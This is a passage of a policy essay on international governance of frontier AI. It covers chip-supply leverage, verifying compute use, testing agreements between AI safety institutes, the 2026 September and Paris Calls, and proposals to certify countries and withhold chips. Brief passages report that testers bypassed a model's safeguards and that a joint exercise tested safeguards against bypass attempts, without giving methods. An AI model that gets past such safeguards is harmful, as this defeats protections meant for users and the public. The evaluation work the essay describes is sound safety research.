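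Penalties should therefore start early and stay narrow. The supplier could first pause new deliveries to the operator responsible, then remove it from the approved list, and restrict the whole country only if its government refused to act. Incident reporting should continue throughout these steps. The clause should outlast the delivery contract, as nuclear safeguards do, because a model can remain dangerous after its developer has replaced the chips used to train it.

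### How a supplier would notice a breach

A missing chip is easier to detect than a missing evaluation, because a supplier can record serial numbers and send someone to count the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security already keeps an export control officer in the UAE. One officer can check some deliveries but can hardly tell what tens of thousands of processors are computing.

To check how the chips are used, the supplier would need the data centre's records. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers billing records and electricity monitoring good enough to use now, at least for rough detection. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise its work. Chips that reliably count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they are still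 years away.

These methods could reveal an undeclared training run, but not whether a developer had tested the resulting model properly. To check that, the supplier would need its own testers to repeat some of the evaluations, and the right to question the developer's staff. A concealed incident would be even harder to discover, because the only evidence might be a few logs on the developer's servers. Protecting whistleblowers would probably do more to uncover such incidents than any device on the chip.

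Nuclear inspectors had a comparable problem, because an ordinary safeguards agreement mostly gives them access to facilities that the government has declared. The Additional Protocol widens that access. It is now in force in 146 countries, though Argentina and Brazil still cooperate with the United States without it. A supplier of AI chips should ask for similarly wide access from the start, because a partner is least likely to carry out a secret training run in a data centre it has declared.

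### How long the leverage lasts

The United States currently has strong leverage. Nvidia is American, and although TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, American export law covers many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. G42 and Humain were willing to give up Huawei, which suggests that rich buyers still strongly prefer American chips.

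Europe also has leverage through ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, but it is hard to target. The Netherlands could refuse to license a machine for a chip factory in Taiwan, but that would affect every AI developer, including the careful ones, so the EU could not easily use it to make one laboratory in California accept an evaluation. The EU would also need the Dutch government's agreement, and the US government also has a say because the machines contain American parts.

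A supplier has most leverage before it delivers. Reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a nuclear supplier can eventually shut down a plant by stopping deliveries. An AI chip keeps working for years without a new shipment, but the buyer still wants newer chips. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a buyer cut off today would need sixteen times as much computing power to match the frontier in two years, after four doublings. But it could still train models as powerful as today's, and probably better ones as training methods improve. The threat of a cut-off therefore works better on a company that wants to lead the industry than on one whose existing chips are enough to do harm.

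Ansari also warns that control over supply is weakening as more countries learn to make advanced chips. The technology needed for strict verification could take several years to develop and another four to spread widely. By then the United States may no longer be able to insist on strict verification. This is a good reason to put basic duties into contracts now, such as keeping records and admitting inspectors, and to add better devices when they exist.

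The usual objection is that strict terms send buyers to other suppliers. Nvidia made a version of this argument against the diffusion rule, and Vietnam's choice of Russia gives it some support. If Malaysia bought Huawei chips instead, the United States would lose the sale and could no longer see what happened in the data centre. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the argument, but it could still be right.

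The number of buyers who leave will depend on which conditions they dislike. Outside testing costs little compared with a data centre worth billions of dollars, and a buyer that has dropped Huawei and promised matching investment has already accepted more expensive terms. Buyers are more likely to object to delays, to foreigners reading their commercial secrets, and to the risk that a safety inspector is a spy. An independent testing body and strict limits on the use of its findings would address some of these objections. Buyers would also want protection from sudden rule changes. A section 123 agreement usually lasts decades, but the United States altered its chip rules for Singapore within days of announcing the change.

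Suppliers could reduce the risk further by agreeing on common terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to do this for nuclear exports, and Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would do something similar for AI. But common terms on AI safety would need the support of the United States, which decides who gets Nvidia's chips and has so far used that power to keep them from China and to attract investment to the US.

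## Agreements between governments on testing frontier models and reporting incidents

The United States decides who gets its chips but does not publicly require buyers to test the models they train. Governments have pursued testing through separate agreements. Since 2024, several have signed memoranda between their AI safety institutes, and in the autumn of 2026 two groups of leaders called for common evaluations and shared incident reports. Almost none of these texts is legally binding.

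### The American and British institutes

In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI safety institutes. Governments use such memoranda to record what they intend to do, normally without taking on legal duties. The institutes planned to align their testing methods, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and exchange staff. The memorandum did not entitle either institute to see a company's unreleased model.

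In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that let it test their major new models before and after release. The institute could share its findings with the developer but could not stop a release.

Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their public release. They examined whether the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development. Each institute ran its own tests and passed the findings to the developer. The testers could usually get around Claude's built-in safeguards, a weakness they knew other models shared. Anthropic still released the model, which it was entitled to do.

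The partnership between the British and American institutes changed in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI can still work with British testers on benchmarks of hacking ability, but it will be an awkward partner for European regulators who want help with enforcement.

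In September 2025, the two governments promised further work between the institutes under the Technology Prosperity Deal, a wider agreement that was also non-binding. The United States suspended that deal in December over trade disagreements. Neither side appears to have formally ended the 2024 memorandum, but the suspension shows the risk of putting safety testing in the same package as tariffs.

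Britain's access to frontier models also depends on the companies. In April, AISI attracted foreign interest by testing Claude Mythos and showing that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Later in the year, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Although AISI is one of the most capable testers in the world, it apparently could not require Anthropic to give it access.

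A smaller country can learn a great deal about testing from an agreement with Britain, but it still has to ask the developer for the model. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) summarises a memorandum of May 2026 under which Britain and Australia aim to share information on new capabilities and the best ways to test for them. Australia was still setting up its AI safety institute when it signed. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* likewise announces an "intent" to deepen cooperation between the two countries' institutes.

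### The international network and its joint tests

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates the network, according to a press release from DSIT, the British technology ministry. Members do not have to take part in any particular test or act on the results.

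The network has run three joint exercises that are worth describing, because they were designed mainly to improve the tests themselves:

- **A trial run, 2024.** Members tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it had been given, and on several languages. They wanted to learn how different institutes could reproduce each other's results.
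- **Safeguards in ten languages, 2025.** Members put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models, in languages ranging from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the grading: a second AI model marked the answers, and human reviewers did not always agree with it.
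- **AI agents, 2025.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. One group tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another for hacking ability. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and deliberately gave less attention to the models' scores.

The second exercise is the most useful for a partner state. If Kenya relied on an English-language evaluation from London, it could miss weaknesses that its own population would encounter. This is a good reason for local testing even where two countries trust each other completely.

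The network has been less useful for judging unreleased models. Its early exercises used open-weight models because every member could download and run the same copy. To repeat them on an unreleased frontier model, the network would need the developer to trust ten governments with the model's closely guarded weights, or at least give each government a secure connection to the model.

### The EU's partnerships

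The EU works with many partners on AI but shares very few rules with them. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps its cooperation with twelve partners: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Singapore, Taiwan, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Israel. Much of this cooperation consists of data centres, research projects and investment.

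The EU discusses AI with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through Digital Partnerships, and with India through a Trade and Technology Council. A similar council with the United States is inactive. In April 2026 the Commission said it was talking to the US government about a new dialogue on digital technologies.

These texts commit governments to little, as their wording shows. Canada and the EU call themselves "the Participants" in the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Treaty drafters normally write "the Parties" and use "participants" to signal that a text is not legally binding. Such a partnership can prepare common testing methods, but it gives the AI Office no authority in Canada.

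Since December 2025 the EU has been negotiating a Strategic Partnership Agreement with the UAE that would include AI. It has concluded binding treaties of this type with Canada and Japan. Such agreements tend to contain broad promises to cooperate, but the EU could ask the UAE for something more specific, such as a duty to notify it of serious incidents in Emirati data centres.

EU member states also sign their own AI agreements. Blablová and colleagues find that France, Germany and Poland are the most active, and that India, the UAE and Canada have signed the most agreements with member states. France can promise investment or research in an agreement with the UAE, but it cannot decide how the Commission will treat an Emirati frontier model under the AI Act.

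| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Who takes part | What access does it give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements of 2024 | No, they are voluntary | The American institute, OpenAI and Anthropic | Major new models, before and after release |
| US–UK memorandum | No | The two institutes | None of its own |
| UK–Australia memorandum | No | The two institutes | None of its own |
| International network | No | Ten founding members | Models that members can already use |
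| EU Digital Partnerships | No | The EU and one partner each | None |
| Planned EU–UAE agreement | Probably, once in force | The EU and the UAE | Still under negotiation |

### Why a test result stops at the border

Suppose AISI finds that a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack. The AI Office can read the published finding and use its own powers to demand documents or test the model itself. But EU law does not require it to accept AISI's conclusion, and a British finding that the model is harmless would not excuse the developer from its duties in Europe. An aircraft certificate works differently because treaties and statutes set out what another authority must do with it.

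Differences in method can lead institutes to publish different results for the same model. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, an institute that reports the average will publish 10%. An institute that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will publish about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Both figures are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying.

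Negative results are even harder to compare. If a model fails in all of 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator who reads only that the model "did not succeed" cannot tell whether the testers tried 30 times or 3,000.

As of April 2026, Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluations at the institutes' next meeting in July. To make results comparable, the guidance would have to cover how many attempts models get and how answers are marked, as well as the details that Christoph wants every report to record.

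Testers' access is often confidential, which may be harder to fix. A developer lets testers see an unreleased model on condition that they protect its secrets. Governments may also classify results on weapons. The published report then leaves out the details a foreign regulator would need to check it. A court reviewing a fine or a sales ban would want to see that evidence, and so would the developer's lawyers.

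Institutes also do not issue certificates. The British institute has said from the beginning that it is not a regulator and does not declare any system "safe". Its reports describe what a model could do under certain conditions, and a regulator still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

A more basic obstacle to exchanging incident reports is that many governments do not collect them reliably. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, covered 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some governments may have systems that they do not publicise, but most of these countries would still have few reports to share under a treaty.

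A bilateral agreement could start by requiring only that each regulator consider its partner's evaluation and give written reasons if it set the result aside. Each regulator would still make its own judgement. The reasons would also show the testers what they needed to change before anyone could rely on their work.

### The September Call

Several serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026 brought the subject to heads of government. The first result was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Norway and Finland and dated 21 September. The statement calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified evaluators sufficient access. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an international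 institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is slightly odd, because a company can drop its own testing rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. For testing to be mandatory in any useful sense, a government has to require it, and the Call does not commit any signatory to pass such a law.

The official list has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The states include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the UAE, and several of them buy or host a lot of AI. The United States and China, which lead AI development, are not on the list. The United Kingdom, France and Japan are also absent.

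### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video link. The meeting ended with a political promise, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada published the same text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), labelled a "diplomatic statement".

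News reports disagree about who signed. Global News listed Japan among the supporters, but the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), has only six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The confusion probably arose because Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Five of the six had already signed the September Call, so France, which hosted the Paris meeting, was the only new signatory.

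It added ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, along with four civil society organisations. Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the signatories' commitments. Developers will publish the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, give qualified independent evaluators access, and build in ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Together they will develop a common evaluation framework based on the network's work and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. They will also consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

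The signatories also plan a public repository of evaluation results in a standard format, similar to the reusable paperwork that Christoph proposed for the EU. The repository will contain only "non-sensitive" results, so it will probably exclude the most worrying findings, such as how a model helped with a weapon. The governments would need a second, confidential system for those findings, with agreed rules on who may read them.

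Critics object that these promises are not binding. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

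These critics are right about enforcement, but the Call may still be worth having. The American developers that signed it made their promises alongside foreign governments without waiting for the US government to approve. If Anthropic again refuses to let a national institute test a model, the institute can at least point to a public commitment, although this will embarrass the company more than hurt it.

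In an interview published that day, largely about protecting children, Macron said that France would promote European regulation and push "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to do the same (Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026)). He called this the beginning of regulation for frontier AI. But Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that the list of participants contained no official EU representative. The Commission's absence is hard to explain, because it would have to propose any European regulation and already has the strongest legal powers over these models.

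After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said that states might supervise models in different ways, according to Libnanews. Her position would fit an equivalence decision or an agreement on test results much better than a treaty that copied the AI Act.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed a permanent "technology stability board". It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments. The open letter on enforcing the AI Act that Uuk describes also asks EU leaders to support the idea.

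The board does not exist yet. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it was urgent to "set something up very quickly". When reporters asked whether it would happen, he did not answer directly, saying, "We're working with our allies." Global News (2026) reported his remarks from a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa.

One encouraging feature of the Financial Stability Board is that its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, so governments could set up an equivalent for AI without ratifying a treaty. Members review each other's financial rules and publish the results, which puts some pressure on those that fall behind.

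However, that board's members are mostly finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, and many can order a domestic bank to change its behaviour. If the AI version consisted of safety institutes that need a company's permission to test its model, its recommendations would have little force. The AI board would therefore work best once several members had passed their own laws, and it could help them write compatible ones.

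### Why Washington refuses, and what it agreed with Beijing

*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

His administration had given fuller reasons before. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and values that were not American, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the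 United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

Some of these objections apply to UN institutions much more than to a bilateral agreement. China would have no influence over the text of an agreement between the United States and Canada, and the United States could veto every change. The United States already accepts European findings on aircraft without regarding them as global government. The objection to regulation itself is harder to answer, because an administration that does not want mandatory tests at home has no reason to promise them to Canada.

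The White House prefers a voluntary approach. On 29 September, executives from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI under control. The pledge has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026), while the same companies risk large fines in the EU.

The United States is nevertheless willing to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, though neither the United States nor China signed the Call. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

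A channel of this kind lets each government warn the other but gives neither access to the other's models. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident, how quickly a government has to report it, and who is available to respond at any hour. Each government can report only what its own developers tell it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China could similarly add a duty to notify each other of AI incidents without agreeing on how to regulate developers.

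### After the American midterms

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters' worries about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' win, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU may get some help in the G20, where Britain will hold the presidency in 2027 and wants to give AI a prominent place.

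The elections change less than EU officials might hope. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, but the president still conducts negotiations with other countries. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so the Democrats would also need many Republican votes. Ordinary legislation needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

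Even without a treaty, Congress could write CAISI into law, pay for more testers, or try to add an incident-reporting requirement to a bill the president wants to sign. Any of these would give the EU a stronger American counterpart. The Commission would probably achieve more by helping American lawmakers with these measures than by asking them to endorse a global pact.

### Do voluntary agreements lead to binding ones?

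Voluntary agreements between governments sometimes become binding, and the most relevant precedent concerns incident reports. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what governments should tell each other after a release of radioactive material. Few people paid attention until the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 and the Soviet Union was slow to inform its neighbours. Negotiators then used the guidelines as a basis for a binding convention, which opened for signature that September and which the Soviet Union signed.

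Rules on trade in dangerous chemicals became binding more slowly. From 1989, two UN agencies ran a voluntary system in which a government could refuse imports of certain banned pesticides and chemicals. Officials had almost a decade of practice with it by 1998, when states turned it into the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it, so even a successful move from voluntary to binding rules can leave out an important country.

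Other voluntary texts have not become binding. In 2018, Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, which hundreds of companies and dozens of governments joined. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) draws on it as a model for AI. The 2018 Call has not become a treaty. Its principles were broad enough for nearly everyone to accept, which also made them hard to turn into duties.

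At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, catalogued in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to say when a risk would be intolerable. Governments also promised to work on risk thresholds. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, severe risks had almost disappeared from the discussion. The draft statement, published in Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), drew a complaint that it omitted the security risks of superintelligent systems. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final version. Britain's reasons, reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, included a lack of "practical clarity" on global governance.

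But the companies' promises carried over into later rules. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* noted that drafts of the EU's Code of Practice were making progress on risk management while political interest at the summit faded. The final Code asks for much the same kind of framework as the companies had promised, and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. In September 2025 California went further, with a law requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The diplomats helped settle what a frontier safety law should contain, though they did not produce a treaty.

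On this evidence, voluntary agreements best prepare the way for binding ones when they contain specific procedures that lawmakers can copy. A shock like Chernobyl can greatly speed up the move to binding agreements, but only if a draft already exists. The danger is that a government treats signing a voluntary agreement as a substitute for legislation, which Martin-Bariteau suspects Canada of doing.

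The September Call and most of the Paris text are too general to serve as draft laws. The Paris signatories could improve on their text fairly easily by agreeing on a one-page incident form, a deadline for sending it and a list of officials to receive it, then practising with invented incidents. Norway or Canada could make the form compulsory for developers at home without waiting for the United States, and any later treaty could adopt it.

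## Proposals to certify whole countries and exclude the rest

A government can sign the Paris Call and then do nothing without losing any trade. Under two detailed proposals, by contrast, countries that regulate frontier AI well enough would trade freely with each other in AI products or chips and refuse to trade in them with everyone else. Both proposals involve many countries, but the pressure to regulate would come from each government's decisions about its own trading partners.

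### Auditing governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Its auditors would not test OpenAI's models. They would examine whether the American government had suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. The plan has five steps:

1. Governments with leading AI industries pass their own licensing and liability laws, and help other countries set up similar regulators.
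2. A group of governments creates the organisation, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The organisation audits each country and certifies those that meet the standards.
4. Certified countries ban imports of AI products if any country in the supply chain lacks a certificate.
5. They also refuse to export chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The last step is optional, as is a stricter rule that requires a country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a trading partner and hope that another government will do it. Under the stricter rule, a government that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own certificate.

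As an example of the standards, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for training runs above 10^24 operations, for the firms that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The computing and chip limits are fairly consistent, since a thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at a quarter of full speed, would take about 46 days to perform 10^24 operations. But 10^24 is only a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, and far more companies can reach it now than in 2023.

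The main reason to certify countries is secrecy. The United States would not want international inspectors, some of them perhaps Chinese, to learn how its laboratories train their models. Under this plan, only the American regulator would inspect the laboratories, and the auditors would check the regulator. The drawback is that the auditors would have to rely on the regulator's account of much of what happens there.

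Secrecy would affect the standards too. If an American company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall, but explaining why could reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons. They accept that other countries would find this less convincing.

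The certificate would cover only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. The paper leaves those fields out because governments often do not publish the rules for them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. An auditor would have the same difficulty. A country could hold a valid certificate while its army trained a dangerous model without effective supervision.

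### The aviation and money-laundering precedents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, already audits countries in this way. It checks whether a government can supervise its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but national regulators can act on the same standards. If the FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can ban that country's airlines from the United States. A government can also act alone in an emergency. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after a Russia-bound airliner crashed in the Sinai desert.

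Governments rely on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created, to assess other countries' controls on money laundering. It checks whether a country has the right laws and uses 11 defined outcomes to judge whether they work. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which gives banks elsewhere reason to treat their payments with suspicion. AI auditors would need a similar test of results, because a country could pass a strong law but give its regulator too few staff to enforce it.

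Trager and colleagues cite two figures in support of these precedents. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better aircraft and engines explain much of the improvement in air safety, so ICAO can claim only part of the credit. The rise in FATF compliance shows that governments respond to listing, but not that criminals launder less money, which is very hard to measure.

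The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying too heavily on audits of a country's regulatory system. The United States would presumably have passed almost any audit of its aviation oversight when the FAA approved the aircraft. Other governments would still need the right to question an individual AI model.

### Finding the AI in an import

The import ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Although an aviation regulator can see which country an airliner comes from, a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported car's brakes. Trager and colleagues would require a certificate from any country that trained an AI involved in developing a product, which, taken literally, would cover the car.

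These proposals cite forestry as one possible method. Nobody can tell by looking at a plank whether the wood was sustainably grown, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles it. Software is harder to trace because a company can download an open-weight model, retrain it slightly and sell it under another name, and thousands of firms may then use it without telling their customers.

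A narrower ban would work better. It could cover only access to frontier models and products that run directly on them. Few companies sell such models, so a regulator could require each supplier to name the model its product runs on and fine those that lie. This ban would not cover the brakes, but they have to pass their own safety tests anyway.

Protectionism is a second danger. A government might vote against certifying a country because that country's chatbots compete with its own. President Trump's threat to "decertify" Canadian aircraft shows how easily governments can use safety certificates to put pressure on each other in trade disputes. Trager and colleagues think world trade law would allow the bans if they do not discriminate arbitrarily. That condition would discourage blatant abuse, but trade cases take years. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to independent auditors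 would help sooner. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs testing schemes for electrical goods, also has a useful rule that forbids countries to repeat tests a recognised body has already done, so that they cannot use extra tests to keep out foreign products.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would withhold chips instead of banning imports. Chips are much easier to count than traces of AI in a car. His plan builds up in this order:

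- **Domestic law.** Developers notify their government before a training run above about 10^26 operations, and later submit a risk assessment. They protect their models from theft and admit independent testers. Large data centres report how customers use them.
- **An international agency.** It turns the national rules into common safeguards and checks compliance, eventually by inspecting data centres. It would look at companies and their facilities more directly than the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose.
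- **The Secure Chips Agreement.** Members keep their laws in line with the safeguards and track their most advanced AI chips. They promise not to export large quantities of such chips to a country that the agency has not found compliant.

A country outside the agreement could no longer build large clusters of the newest chips, but it could still buy ordinary ones. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so the ban would not affect phones or cars. A country that later met the safeguards could start importing the advanced chips again.

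The order follows nuclear history, in which governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Article III of that treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the agency's safeguards apply to it.

The chip agreement would have four phases. Members would first give each chip an identity number and register its owner, and reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin. Random audits and security features built into the chips would follow. Members would withhold chips from countries with poor AI safety rules only in the last phase. This sequence is practical because the United States already wants to stop smuggling and could pay for the early phases without agreeing to the last one.

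Belfield thinks supply is concentrated enough for the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to run the agreement by themselves. He also expects countries with strict rules to resent supplying a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by not having such rules. Some large buyers, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might object to new limits. China might too, although American export controls already restrict its purchases, and the agreement would at least set out how it could get them lifted. He considers an agency without China more likely than one with it.

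The plan's first step is further from completion than when Belfield wrote it. An American executive order then required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Without a federal law on frontier models, the United States, the most important chip supplier, would not meet the conditions it was supposed to impose on its customers. Belfield also expected the whole structure to take years or decades to build, and control over chip supply may well weaken before it is finished.

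### When would a state join?

Suppose a coalition excludes outsiders from both its market and its chips. Let *M* be the yearly profit that a state makes from selling AI products to members, and *K* the yearly value to it of the chips they supply. Let *C* be its yearly cost of compliance, including delays and any secrets it has to reveal. Members might not carry out their threat, so let *p* be the chance that they do. The state joins if

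*p* × (*M* + *K*) > *C*

These invented figures, in billions of dollars a year, show how much the answer depends on the kind of state:

| | Small importer | Poor state with few chips | Host of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from members' markets (*M*) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Value of members' chips (*K*) | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Chance of exclusion (*p*) | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Expected loss outside | 1.2 | 0.05 | 10 |
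| Cost of compliance (*C*) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Does it join? | Yes | No | No |

The small importer joins mainly to get chips. It has no frontier developer to slow down, and members lose almost nothing by excluding it.

The host has far more to lose, and would join if it believed the threat, since 40 is more than 30. But it has good reason to doubt the threat. If companies in member countries earn an extra $100 billion a year by using the host's models, a complete ban would hurt the members more than the host. The zero for chips slightly overstates the host's independence, because a host like the United States still relies on Taiwanese factories.

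Members could make the threat more believable by banning uncertified models only in hospitals, banks and government offices, where they could switch suppliers more cheaply. The host's own law could matter even more. If the host already required most of the tests, joining might add only $5 billion in costs, and the host would join even if the chance of exclusion were only 25%. Belfield is therefore right to put domestic law first.

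The game leaves out the benefit of safer AI, because a small state gets most of that benefit whether it joins or not. A host would gain a lot from making its own developers more careful, but it could do that with a domestic law and stay out of the coalition.

The bargain is unfair to the poor state, which would lose its few chips because it cannot afford a regulator, even though nobody there is training a dangerous model. Trager and colleagues propose letting the international organisation supervise companies for any state that asks, while the state itself imposes the penalties. If that cut the poor state's cost from $200 million to $40 million, it would have just enough reason to join.

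ICAO already gives help of this kind. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site. Meeting AI rules could cost even less, because a country with no data centre above the 1,000-chip limit could simply declare that and accept an occasional check.

Poorer states would also want a say in the standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves seats on its board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, balanced by seats for other countries. Reserved seats may be necessary to persuade powerful states to join, but they would also revive the familiar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty that countries which already have a technology decide who else may have it.

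### Starting without the United States and China

If the two leading AI powers won't join, other countries could begin without them, possibly led by Canada. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers at a June 2026 meeting of policy specialists at the British High Commission in Ottawa argued for an authority over AI companies that would be separate from both Washington and Beijing. "Middle powers" here means countries such as Canada, Britain and Japan, which have some influence over AI but are not superpowers.

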